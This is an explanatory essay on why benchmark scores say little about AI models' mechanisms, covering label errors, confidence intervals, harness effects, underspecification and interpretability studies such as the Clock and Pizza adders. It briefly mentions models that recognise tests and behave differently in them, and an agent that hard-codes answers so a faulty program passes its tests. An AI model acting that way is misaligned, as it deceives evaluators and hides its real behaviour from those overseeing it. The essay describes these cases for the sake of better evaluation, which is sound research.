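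ImageNet shows how scoring can go wrong. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of its images have more than one plausible label, though the answer key accepts only one. The competition compensated by allowing five guesses, but this also gave odd results. For a photograph labelled "miniature schnauzer", a list that includes the right breed counts as correct even if it also includes "tiger" and "shovel", while a list with two other kinds of schnauzer and a street sign that is in the picture counts as an error. When researchers rescored models using expert labels and allowed several per image, the gaps between models shrank.

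Faulty items matter most once models approach the top of the scale. On MNIST, an old benchmark of handwritten digits, the best methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy, or 13 mistakes in 10,000 test images. A difference of three or four images between two such models may depend on digits that people cannot read either. A benchmark is saturated when it has too few informative items left to separate the best models. If 5% of a test's answers are wrong, a model that always answers correctly will score about 95%. A model that scores 99% must have matched many of the wrong answers, which suggests that it was exposed to the answer key.

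Whether a benchmark result carries over to actual use depends partly on the harness, the software that writes the prompts, provides any tools, sets the number of attempts and extracts the model's answer. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied one small part of the harness by running 16 models with and without an instruction to reason step by step, keeping the other settings the same. With the instruction, 14 models did better on reasoning tasks and nine did better on knowledge tasks, while Gemma-7B, an older Google model, did worse on both. Adding tools, longer memory or repeated attempts changes the harness far more. A score therefore measures a model together with its harness, and a customer who runs the model in different software may get different results. Results can also fail to carry over because a model recognises tests and behaves differently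 in them.

### What a confidence interval covers

Evaluators often publish a confidence interval with a score. Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 items correctly, or 80%. The usual approximate 95% interval is

0.80 ± 1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 500) ≈ 0.80 ± 0.035

or 76.5% to 83.5%. If someone repeatedly drew 500 items at random from the same source and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's accuracy over the whole source. With 50,000 items the margin would shrink to about a third of a percentage point.

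The formula uses only the score and the number of items, so the interval would be just as narrow if the model had memorised the answers, or if the items tested something other than the ability in the benchmark's name. The best model in the study by Recht and colleagues scored 82.9% on the original 50,000 images, with an interval of 82.5% to 83.2%, and 72.2% on the new ones. A larger original test set would only have narrowed the interval around 82.9%.

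Comparing two models requires a separate calculation. Suppose a second model scores 78% on the same 500 items. The items that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help show which is better. If only the first model is right on 30 items and only the second on 20, the gap is 10 items, or 2 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.8 points. The two could easily be equally good, even though the first would rank higher on a leaderboard. Rankings replicate well when the differences between models are large, as they were between AlexNet and its successors.

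### Why a score explains little

Even if all four premises hold, a score is only a count of successes. Two models could each answer 80% of a set of medical questions correctly, one with scattered mistakes and the other with a mistake on every question that contains the word "not". A doctor who saw only the scores would not know that rephrasing a question in the negative will make the second model fail. A score also doesn't show why a model succeeded. The model may have relied on a shortcut, a feature that happened to accompany the right answers in the test. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models can do and what people know about how they do it.

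Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, argues that benchmarks can widen the gap between a score and the ability it is meant to measure. Researchers assume that a good score shows the broader ability, so they design systems to score well, and over time they come to define the ability as whatever the benchmark detects. Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it, rests on the assumption that the real target stays fixed, whereas Kalaitzidis thinks the target changes too.

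Under Kalaitzidis's strict test, a benchmark fails if a system without the claimed mechanism can pass it, or if the results do not single out a system that has the mechanism. Four additions would fail as a test of adding, since program B in the earlier example passes by looking up the answers. His main example is a 2026 proposal by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik for machines that learn on their own from experience. They suggest measuring how many attempts a machine needs to learn a new task, compared with a person, and how many hours of speech it needs to reach a child's level of language. Kalaitzidis objects that earlier training could let a machine match the human number of attempts without learning from feedback during the task. He suggests disrupting that feedback instead, which should hurt the performance of a machine that learns from it but have little effect on one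 that relies on earlier training.

The objection is sound if "learning" means a particular process. It has less force if the goal is only a machine that masters new tasks quickly, because then the number of attempts is what matters. Kalaitzidis accepts that his procedure requires a claim about mechanism and produces only candidate tests, which experiments must then check. He also says the case for it would fail if ordinary benchmarks were shown to predict behaviour in genuinely new conditions just as well.

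In *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) criticizes benchmark-driven research as "largely agnostic to mechanism". Suppose a team changes a network's design and training data at the same time, and the network's benchmark score rises by two points. The new data may have added three points and the new design subtracted one, in which case copying only the design would lower the score. Removing one change at a time would reveal this, but would not explain why the new data helped or when it would stop helping.

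Diaz-Rodriguez would have researchers start from an idea about how a system works, derive a visible pattern that the idea predicts, and design an experiment to look for it. One of his examples is mixup, a method that trains a classifier on blends of two examples with correspondingly blended labels. The idea is that this makes the network behave almost linearly between examples. A researcher can test it by sliding from one input to another,

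x_λ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j

and checking whether the network's output changes roughly in proportion to λ. If it does not, the explanation is wrong, even if mixup raised the benchmark score.

Some researchers distrust targeted experiments because it is easier to adjust one until it confirms a favoured explanation than to manipulate a shared benchmark. Diaz-Rodriguez replies that experimenters can include negative controls, cases where the idea predicts no effect. That helps, but a similar worry motivated DARPA's common tasks. The two kinds of test seem to serve different purposes, since a shared benchmark guards against wishful thinking about whether a method works and a targeted experiment can show why it does.

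### Better tests and internal signals

Neither the disrupted feedback nor the mixup experiment requires anyone to look at activations. Evaluators can repair many weaknesses of benchmarks while still judging models by inputs and outputs, and Dhar and colleagues record decades of suggestions for doing so. Evaluators can publish results for each item, which would expose the model that stumbles over "not". They can write sets of items that differ in one controlled respect. They can also estimate how informative each item is with item response theory, which educational testers use:

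P(model i answers item k correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^−a_k(θ_i − b_k))

Here θ_i is the model's ability, b_k is the item's difficulty, and a_k is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. An item that weak models answer correctly more often than strong ones gets a negative a_k, which can be a sign that its answer key is wrong.

Wang and colleagues tried a different repair on multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, replacing the correct option with "none of the above". A model that works out the answer and fails to find it in the list should choose the new option. Accuracy dropped sharply on the science questions for all six models tested, and it dropped on the mathematics questions for most. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped some models but did not remove the problem. Adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option made little difference to the science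 results. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models depend on seeing the correct option. The models may also avoid "none of the above", perhaps because it is rarely the right answer in the exams they learned from. The comparison with an extra wrong option cannot rule this out, because models should avoid "none of the above" in that version.

Either way, the experiment identifies a specific change to the input that makes the models fail, which could not be learned from their original scores. But someone had to think of that change first, so Wang and colleagues also propose using internal signals to find out what a benchmark requires of a model, in particular whether its questions mostly require recalling facts or reasoning.

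They fed the questions from 24 benchmarks to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight model, and measured two things at every layer before it wrote an answer. One was attention entropy,

H = −Σ_j p_j log p_j

where p_j is the share of attention that the last token of the prompt gives to token j. H is zero if all the attention goes to one token, and it grows as the attention spreads out. The other was sparsity, the share of entries in the activation that are close to zero. Sparsity in the lower layers seemed to sort the benchmarks into an orderly sequence. However, when the researchers added the same ending, "Answer:", to every prompt, the new order correlated with the old one at only 0.37. Much of the pattern had come from how the questions happened to end. Lower-layer sparsity also did not differ significantly between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, with or without the added ending.

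Probes gave a clearer result. The researchers trained them to predict the correct option from activations at the end of the prompt. For Qwen, the best probe beat always choosing the most common answer by 69 percentage points on SciQ and 22 on BioMixQA, which test knowledge, and by 18 on LogiQA and 11 on MathQA, which test reasoning. Probes on two other models showed the same contrast, with almost no gain on the reasoning questions. On average, the contrast remained when the prompt template changed.

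One would expect this if a model retrieves a fact before it starts writing but has to work out a logical answer as it writes. But the evidence is weak. For Qwen, the gap between BioMixQA and LogiQA is only four points, so much of the contrast depends on SciQ. Question difficulty could also explain the contrast, since a probe is unlikely to find the right answer in a model that does not know it. Wang and colleagues did not use patching or ablation to test whether the models use the information the probes detect, and they describe their findings as associations.

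## The argument that input-output success is what matters

Someone who wants correct answers may not care whether a model recalls them before it starts writing or works them out along the way. Many people take this attitude to models in general. In its strongest form, their argument has four premises:

1. What people want from a model is good behaviour in use.
2. Tests can estimate how a model will behave in use.
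3. Knowledge of a model's internals is worth having only so far as it improves that estimate or helps people change the behaviour.
4. Present methods for studying internals do neither better than tests do.

Therefore, people should judge models by their inputs and outputs. The premises come from several authors, some of whom would not accept the conclusion.

Premise 3 treats knowledge as a tool for making decisions, and decision theory has a formula for what such a tool is worth. Suppose a developer has to choose an action a, such as releasing a model or retraining it, and U measures how well things turn out. The developer already has test results T. The value of also learning some internal information I is

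E[max_a E(U | a, T, I)] − max_a E(U | a, T)

The first term is the expected result of choosing after seeing I, and the second is the expected result of choosing on the tests alone. If seeing I would never change the choice, its value is zero. A perfectly rational developer who gets I for free cannot expect a worse result from seeing it, but a real developer might misread it and make a worse choice.

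The formula also shows a gap in premise 4, because internal methods could be worse than tests and still add something to them. If tests catch 60% of serious faults, internal methods catch 40%, and the two miss faults independently, then together they catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.6, or 76%. The conclusion therefore needs the stronger premise that studying internals adds less than putting the same effort into more tests.

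### The comparison with drug trials

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, uses the name "Validation View" for the idea that clinicians may likewise use a medical AI system's output without an explanation if the system has passed the kind of tests that drugs and devices must pass. Holm cites the philosopher Alex John London among those who compare opaque models to drugs, but thinks that passing such tests is often not enough.

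London argues that medical theories have often been a worse guide than trials. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until trials proved them wrong. Researchers cut short a trial of high-dose vitamin supplements in people at high risk of lung cancer because those taking the supplements were getting more cancer and dying more often than the control group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. Structural engineers know the relevant causes well enough to explain why a bridge will stand. Medical knowledge is much patchier, and London thinks careful testing matters more in such a field.

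He asks for far more testing than a benchmark provides. Developers should test a model on several datasets that reflect the variety of real patients, compare it with standard care in trials that measure patients' outcomes, and keep checking it after release. Doctors should use it only for tasks on which it has passed these tests.

The comparison with drugs works best for a model with one job, such as finding an eye disease in photographs of the retina. Like a drug, such a model has a stated use and an outcome that a trial can measure. A general-purpose language model has no list of approved uses, and nobody could run a trial for everything its users might ask. Developers also replace these models often, whereas aspirin is still the same molecule. Some language models can recognise that they are being tested, which a drug cannot do. Researchers can also study a network more easily than a living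 body, because they can record every activation and rerun the same input with one thing changed. Their long failure to explain how lithium works is therefore weak evidence that networks will stay unexplained.

In a well-known case, a model trained on the hospital records of pneumonia patients predicted a lower risk of death for those with asthma than for the others, because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care and the extra care protected them. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who reported the case, preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight on asthma and correct it. London replies that the prediction was right about who would die under existing care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care, which is a different task that requires its own validation.

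That is good advice, but a high score would not have prompted anyone to follow it. The model would do well on held-out records from the same hospitals because they contain the same pattern. A trial in which the model decided admissions could have revealed the problem, though only by putting patients at risk. Changing the asthma entry in a few records and seeing how the predicted risk changed would also have revealed it, if someone had thought to try. Reading the weights of a simple model makes it easier to notice a problem that nobody suspected.

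London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", since a less accurate model misses more disease. But a diagnosis helps only if a clinician acts on it. Suppose 100 patients have a disease, and an opaque model detects 95 of them while an interpretable one detects 88. If doctors act on 80% of the opaque model's warnings and 90% of the interpretable model's, 76 patients get treatment with the opaque model and about 79 with the interpretable one. Grote allows for such cases in *The Allure of Simplicity*, where he treats opacity as a problem to the extent that it could stop people from making sure a model works on new patients, or from combining it well with a clinician's judgement. Both concerns are about results, so they fit premise 3, and a trial of doctors using the model could measure how well the two work together.

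### The objection that people are opaque too

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. People often decide on a hunch and find their reasons afterwards. In an experiment by Petter Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then secretly swapped the photographs, handed them the one they had rejected, and asked them to explain their choice. Most did not notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

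Young (2022) reports a similar view from Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who think people demand explanations from algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand human decisions. *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) extends the point to science, arguing that any generalisation from data may turn out to be wrong, even if people do all the work, so requiring full transparency before trusting an AI system's output may be asking too much.

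In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill argues that people and AI are opaque in different ways, though he does not dispute that AI can be as transparent as people are. The hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and are much the same from one person to the next, so we have a fair idea of what they can lead to. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals. A prejudiced recruiter is usually prejudiced in familiar ways, but an opaque system might discriminate in a way that nobody has thought to look for. Hill says he would not trust people with decisions either if they were as varied and unpredictable as AI systems.

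This reply is really an objection to premise 2, since it concerns how well anyone can predict an opaque system. Our long experience of human beings amounts to a huge test that no new model has been through. But evaluators can test a model in ways they cannot test a person. Cen and Alur point out that a black-box audit of human recruiters would mean asking everyone involved to gather and assess sample applications, and the participants could easily hide their real preferences. Querying a model repeatedly is much easier.

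When people give reasons, they also commit themselves to acting on them. A manager who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience can expect criticism if she later hires someone with less. Her stated reason may therefore predict her later decisions even if it did not cause the first one. In a follow-up to the face experiment, participants who had defended the wrong picture tended to choose that picture when asked again. A model's stated reasons may not influence its later decisions in this way, but evaluators can test whether they do.

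### The objection from complexity

Some critics think nobody will find a useful description of a large network's mechanism. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott compare AI models to the weather in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). Meteorologists do not follow every molecule, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. Such systems have huge numbers of parts with many weak interactions, so scientists study them at a higher level.

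Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that an advanced model can be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to hold in mind. The model's weights fill terabytes, while such an explanation might fill a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If so short a description captured what the model does, they suggest, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation has to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

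They support this with past results from the field. Researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on another dataset it responded most strongly to quite different sentences. A team at Google DeepMind spent months tracing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did one task, and the parts the team identified explained less of the model's behavior when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and in March 2025 DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving work on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

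The compression argument is a strong reason to doubt that a model can be given a complete and readable account, but a weaker reason to doubt that narrow questions about it can be answered. An auditor can find out whether one payment went to a director's brother, even though nobody could summarise all of a large company's accounts in a paragraph. Similarly, there might be a short answer to whether a model uses a patient's ethnicity, even if the rest of its computation cannot be summarised. The failures that Hendrycks and Hiscott list are better evidence for premise 4, although they concern methods available by early 2025.

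Hendrycks and Hiscott still favour working with internals, through representation engineering. This means identifying meaningful patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthening or suppressing them, as in the steering described earlier. They report using it to make models more honest and harder to attack. If those results hold up, they count against premise 4, because changing behaviour is one of the two uses that premise 3 allows. Sarkar's *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* is closer to the four-premise argument. He thinks explanation may never catch up with complexity, but that this is less of a problem than it seems, because a model can be useful even when both it and its explanation are wrong.

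### Who needs reasons as well as results

Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) found that people who ask for interpretability have diverse and sometimes conflicting motives. In *Against Interpretability* (2019), Maya Krishnan argues that the term has no precise meaning for algorithms and that people usually want interpretability as a means to some other goal, such as justifying a decision or preventing discrimination. She thinks they should name that goal directly, because there may be other ways to reach it. This restates premise 3, and its truth depends on whether every such goal concerns only the model's behaviour.

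Discrimination can mostly be detected from a model's inputs and outputs. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to someone who could not have repaid it, but does so because of her ethnicity. The bank has wronged her even though the decision is correct. The fault would show in the model's answer to the same application with a different ethnicity. If "good behaviour" in premise 1 includes answers to inputs like this one as well as to the cases that actually arise, it covers many complaints that seem to be about the model's reasons. The test is harder if the model infers ethnicity from a postcode or a school, because the auditor has to guess which details to change.

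Assigning responsibility requires reasons, usually those of people. When a public agency rejects an application, the applicant needs grounds she can challenge. An article on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, argues that agencies should give the same kind of explanation whether or not they used AI. The agency then stays fully responsible and has to answer questions in ordinary language. Zerilli and colleagues also prefer explanations in terms of aims and beliefs, like those people give for their own actions, to accounts of a system's "architectural innards".

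Much of American law also considers intent, which is one reason Cen and Alur think black-box access is not always enough. One of their examples is Facebook, which around 2017 ranked posts with a formula that gave emotional reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who read about the training procedure could have questioned the formula. The example strongly supports outside-the-box access, but it gives little reason to study activations.

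Consent to medical treatment is a harder case for premise 1. Holm discusses an imagined system that recommends removing both of a cancer patient's breasts, where the only support for the recommendation is that the system is usually accurate. Her doctor is supposed to help her choose according to her values, and cannot do so without knowing why the system ranks this treatment above the others. Holm accepts that proven accuracy may be enough for some medical decisions, but not for those that doctor and patient should make together. The patient lacks some information about results, such as how long similar patients lived after each treatment. Even if she had it, she might reasonably want to know which facts about her own case led to the recommendation.

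Even then, the explanation need not come from internals. One common method, LIME, varies the input, records the output, and fits a simple equation that mimics the model near that case. A clinician might learn from it that sneezing and headache counted towards a diagnosis of flu. Another method colours the parts of a scan that mattered most. Holm admits that doctors may assume the model responded to whatever they themselves see in a coloured area. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a worse problem, which is that the maps produced by one such technique barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values. An explanation like that could reassure a patient without giving her any information about the model, so someone has to test explanations as well as models.

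Scientists often want to learn from a model, and this is a clear exception to premise 3. *Why Interpretable Models Outperform Black Boxes in Biology*, a blog post, describes a hypothetical model that predicts which tumours will respond to treatment with 88% accuracy and also shows that tumours with little oxygen and few immune cells tend not to respond. A researcher then knows what to measure in the next group of patients and which biological process a new drug might target. A more accurate model that gave only predictions would not provide this information. London's caution applies here too, because the pattern may not be causal, and only an experiment on tumours can show whether it is.

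Premise 3 is therefore false as a claim about everything that makes knowledge worth having, but the argument only requires it to hold for deciding whether to rely on a model, where it is more plausible. The argument then depends mostly on premises 2 and 4, except in cases like consent, where people may want reasons for their own sake.

### What would refute the other premises

Both premises are empirical. Premise 2 would be undermined if models passed thorough tests and then repeatedly behaved differently in use. Suppose tests put the rate of some harmful answer at 1 in 1,000 conversations, but users then get it in 1 in 50. A single gap like this would not refute the premise, since evaluators could add the missing cases to the test. It would seriously weaken the premise if the gap kept returning after these additions, or if it appeared only in situations that no test could reproduce. Evaluators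 could support the premise by publishing predictions before each release and comparing them with what happened afterwards.

A fair test of premise 4 requires two equally skilled teams to look for the same hidden faults with the same time and budget, one using only queries and the other also using the model's internals. The premise would fail if the team with internals regularly found more faults, predicted behaviour on new inputs more accurately, or repaired faults with less damage to the model's other abilities. Researchers have begun to run such tests. A win for the query-only team would support the premise only for the methods used, and would need rechecking as methods change.

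### Experiments that reveal strategy

Premise 2 leaves open what kind of test to use. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, take a middle position. They want evaluators to experiment on behaviour to find out how AI agents, models that take a series of actions in a changing environment, reach their results. They compare two negotiators who win the same discount, one by finding common ground and the other by making threats. Anyone who recorded only the discount would rate them equally.

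They define the problem using policies, meaning an agent's rules for choosing actions. Let M(π) be the score of policy π, and let φ(π) be a property that evaluators care about, such as robustness. The score fails to identify the property if two policies exist for which

M(π_A) = M(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B)

A behavioural test is a further measurement B, taken from the agent's actions, for which

φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B) ⇒ B(π_A) ≠ B(π_B)

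For example, two agents might each edit a faulty program so that it passes every supplied test. One hard-codes the answers to the failing cases, and the other corrects the underlying error. The size and structure of their edits could serve as B. Only the second agent's program is likely to work on other inputs.

Robotics offers real examples. Tim Seyde and colleagues found that simulated robots' controllers scored as well as conventional ones on standard benchmarks when restricted to full power or none. Such abrupt movements could damage a physical robot. Antonin Raffin and colleagues compared trained walking controllers with a simple oscillator that did not use the robot's sensors. The oscillator was competitive on the usual benchmarks, and it kept working when the researchers added noise to the sensors, while the trained controllers got much worse.

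Experimenters can also change an agent's surroundings one feature at a time. Cherep and colleagues built software that intercepts web pages before an agent sees them and alters details such as a product's price or rating. If the agent then chooses differently, the altered detail is the likely cause. They found that leading agents were far more sensitive than human shoppers to all the details the researchers varied, including small nudges. Counting completed purchases would not have revealed this, but the researchers could discover it without examining the agents' activations.

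Their definition requires B to differ whenever the property differs, which nobody can check for policies they have not seen. It also allows B to differ when the property does not. For example, a long edit to a program may come from special cases written in by hand, or from a bug that needed a long repair. The experimenter also still has to decide which property to look for.

Cherep and colleagues think performance contests work well when the score captures what people care about, and they do not want to abolish them. They also do not accept premise 4 as it stands. They think mechanistic interpretability complements their own approach and can support strong claims about causes within a model, although they find it hard to turn such claims into descriptions of behaviour that hold across environments. They suggest that behavioural tests could identify a pattern, such as an agent's excessive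 response to ratings, and that researchers could then use mechanistic methods to investigate how the model produces it.

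## Same answers from different mechanisms

Two agents can earn the same score with different strategies, and a well-chosen further test can often distinguish them. But any finite set of tests leaves other possible mechanisms that would also pass. This underdetermination is a mathematical fact, but its practical importance depends on which mechanisms training produces and whether users will encounter inputs for which those mechanisms produce different outputs.

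### What outside experiments can identify

In "Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956), the mathematician Edward Moore asked what an experimenter can learn about a machine by pressing its buttons and watching its lights. Moore's machines have a finite number of internal states. The current state determines the output, and the state and input together determine the next state. He proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment, some other machine would give the same results in that experiment but different results in another.

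It is easy to construct a rival machine that matches the original throughout an experiment but differs afterward. If the experiment lasts 1,000 steps, the rival can be a copy of the original with a step counter that makes it print only zeros from step 1,001. A longer experiment would reveal the difference, but another rival could be built to switch after that experiment ends.

Moore's proof puts no limit on how many states the rival machines can have. He also showed that an experimenter who knows in advance how many states a machine has can, under some further conditions, work out its behaviour in a finite experiment. This is little help with a language model because there are too many possible inputs to test. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible ten-token prompts. Even a complete experiment would identify the machine's behaviour but not its mechanism.

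In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine in which programmers have stored every typed conversation of up to an hour where one party's replies are all sensible. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins like the one so far and prints the next reply. It would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge types to a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster. He concluded that intelligence depends on both a system's behaviour and how the system produces it.

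Nobody could build Block's machine, because its list would have more entries than the universe has particles, though his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. A network with a few terabytes of weights cannot store an answer to every prompt either, so success on varied, unpublished questions is good evidence that it does more than look up replies. Such success is much weaker evidence about which compact procedure the network uses.

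A theorem published in 2026 gives an exact answer to a narrower problem, which is how many changes an evaluator must make to the inputs to find out which of them a system uses. Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, take the example of a model that watches a video of a falling droplet and reports its speed. The correct answer is the distance in pixels, m, times the millimetres per pixel shown by a ruler in the picture, c, times the frame rate, φ. They consider systems whose answers have the form

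π(m, c, φ) = κ m^θ₁ c^θ₂ φ^θ₃

A correct system has all three exponents equal to 1, and a system that ignores the ruler has θ₂ = 0. If an evaluator multiplies the three inputs by a₁, a₂ and a₃, the answer changes by a factor r, where

log r = θ₁ log a₁ + θ₂ log a₂ + θ₃ log a₃

This is one equation with three unknowns. Suppose the evaluator relabels the ruler so that everything appears twice as large, and the reported speed does not change. The system may be tracking the droplet but ignoring the ruler, or it may print the same number for every video. Enlarging the whole picture, ruler included, should leave the speed unchanged, so a system that always prints the same number would pass that check. With n inputs, the evaluator needs at least n independent changes, and making one change larger does not make up for a missing one.

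Khanbayov and colleagues tested three models that accept video. A model could have got a third of the scale readings right without looking at the ruler, by always giving the same well-chosen value. But all three scored at or near zero because they defaulted to round numbers that never matched the scale shown. None could be distinguished from the same model when it was told to ignore the video.

The theorem covers only systems of the form above, and the one model that went through all three kinds of change did not have that form. The theorem also concerns which inputs a system uses, and two systems may use the same inputs but combine them differently.

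### Two ways to add on a circle

The best-known example comes from arithmetic. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. Networks of two slightly different designs answered perfectly, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the two designs used different algorithms.

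In both accounts, the network first places each number a at a point on a circle:

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/59

where k is a whole number that emerges in training. The *Clock* algorithm then adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb

Finally, it gives each candidate answer c the score Q = cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct.

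The *Pizza* algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles:

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on a single line through the centre of the circle. The network therefore only has to find out which line the midpoint is on, or which slice of the pizza. It does this with absolute values, which its MLP layer computes easily, and arrives at the score

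Q = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c)

The first factor is close to zero when the two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. The network compensates by using several circles with different values of k. For two numbers that differ by 10, the factor is about 0.03 on a circle with k = 3, but 0.93 on one with k = 17. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle, accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles it was 91.4%, and with six it returned to 100%.

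The extra factor also helped Zhong and colleagues identify the algorithm. If a network uses Pizza, its score for the correct answer should depend on the difference between the two inputs. They measured this on a scale from 0, for complete dependence, to 1, for none. The result was 0.17 for the network without trainable attention and 0.85 for the one with it. An evaluator with grey-box access could make this measurement, because it needs only the scores behind each answer. The final answers alone would not distinguish the two networks, because both add perfectly.

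Two later papers, by largely the same group of researchers, dispute the conclusion. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes Clock and Pizza as two versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem makes it possible to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 11 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4. Similarly, each group of neurons narrows the sum to a set of candidates, and the network picks the candidate that the groups have in common.

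In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had trained. They examined the neurons just after the attention step, where the Clock and Pizza algorithms should differ, and found the flat disc expected from Pizza in both networks. They concluded that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice".

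If they are right, the field's standard example of two algorithms is really one algorithm with variations, although the measured difference in the output scores still needs an explanation. Whether two networks use the "same" mechanism also depends on how detailed the description is. These researchers disagreed even though they could all read every weight of networks with only 3,481 possible inputs.

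### Equal scores and unequal generalisation

The two adders agree on every possible input, so a user has no reason to prefer one. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) studied models that agree on the usual test but disagree elsewhere. They took BERT, a Google language model from 2018, and fine-tuned it 100 times on the same examples. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

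The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, as "She turned to him" follows from "Finally she turned back to him". On held-out examples from the usual source, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples.

The researchers then tested the copies on examples designed to catch one shortcut, assuming that a first sentence implies a second whenever the second uses only words from the first. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", though both use the same words. On pairs like this one, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Even the best copies did poorly, but the original score did not show how much the copies differed.

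The weights contained a sign of the difference. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later research that grouped the 100 models by whether one model's weights could be gradually changed into another's without doing the task badly along the way. The groups almost matched the split between models that relied on the shortcut and models that generalised better. But a researcher could not have told from the weights alone which group relied on the shortcut, or what the shortcut was.

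In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and a large group of colleagues, mostly at Google, called the general problem *underspecification*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in other conditions. They found examples in image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records, often by changing only the random numbers used in training. Distribution shift can lower every model's accuracy, which more varied tests may reveal. Underspecification also makes it harder to choose between models, because their scores on held-out data do not show which will do best under the shift.

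Newer models have similar weaknesses. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, propose a competition built on olympiad mathematics problems in which a program can vary details such as the sides of a triangle. They report that these variants can mislead recent models, including GPT 5.2 and Gemini Pro. A model that answers the original problem correctly therefore may not be able to solve other problems of that type.

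### The text-to-SQL experiment

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) ran a small experiment that tried to detect this kind of difference by testing the mechanism directly. They trained two identical language models to turn English requests into SQL, the language used to query databases. One request was "Pull up url from safekeeping copy". The database had a table called "backup" with a column called "website", so the correct query was SELECT website FROM backup. One model saw the database's schema, the list of its tables and columns, during training, so it could match "url" to "website". The other had to learn which names usually went with which words without seeing the schema.

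On new requests, the model trained without schemas got 93.5% of the table and column names right, compared with 99.1% for the model trained with them. Habibi and colleagues argue that a reader who saw the 93.5% figure would wrongly conclude that the model was consulting the database.

Their alternative test uses 100 pairs of prompts that differ in one word of the schema. Let g be the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the wrong one. The change to the schema has an effect of

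Δ = g(original schema) − g(altered schema)

A model passes on a pair if it meets three conditions:

1. The effect is large enough, with |Δ| at least 0.4.
2. Copying the activation for that word from the original run into the altered run, at some single layer, restores at least 90% of the difference.
3. The layer that works most often across all the pairs also works for this one.

The model trained with schemas passed on 76 pairs, and the other passed on 59. Habibi and colleagues say this separates the models better than accuracy does, since the gap is 17 points instead of about 5.

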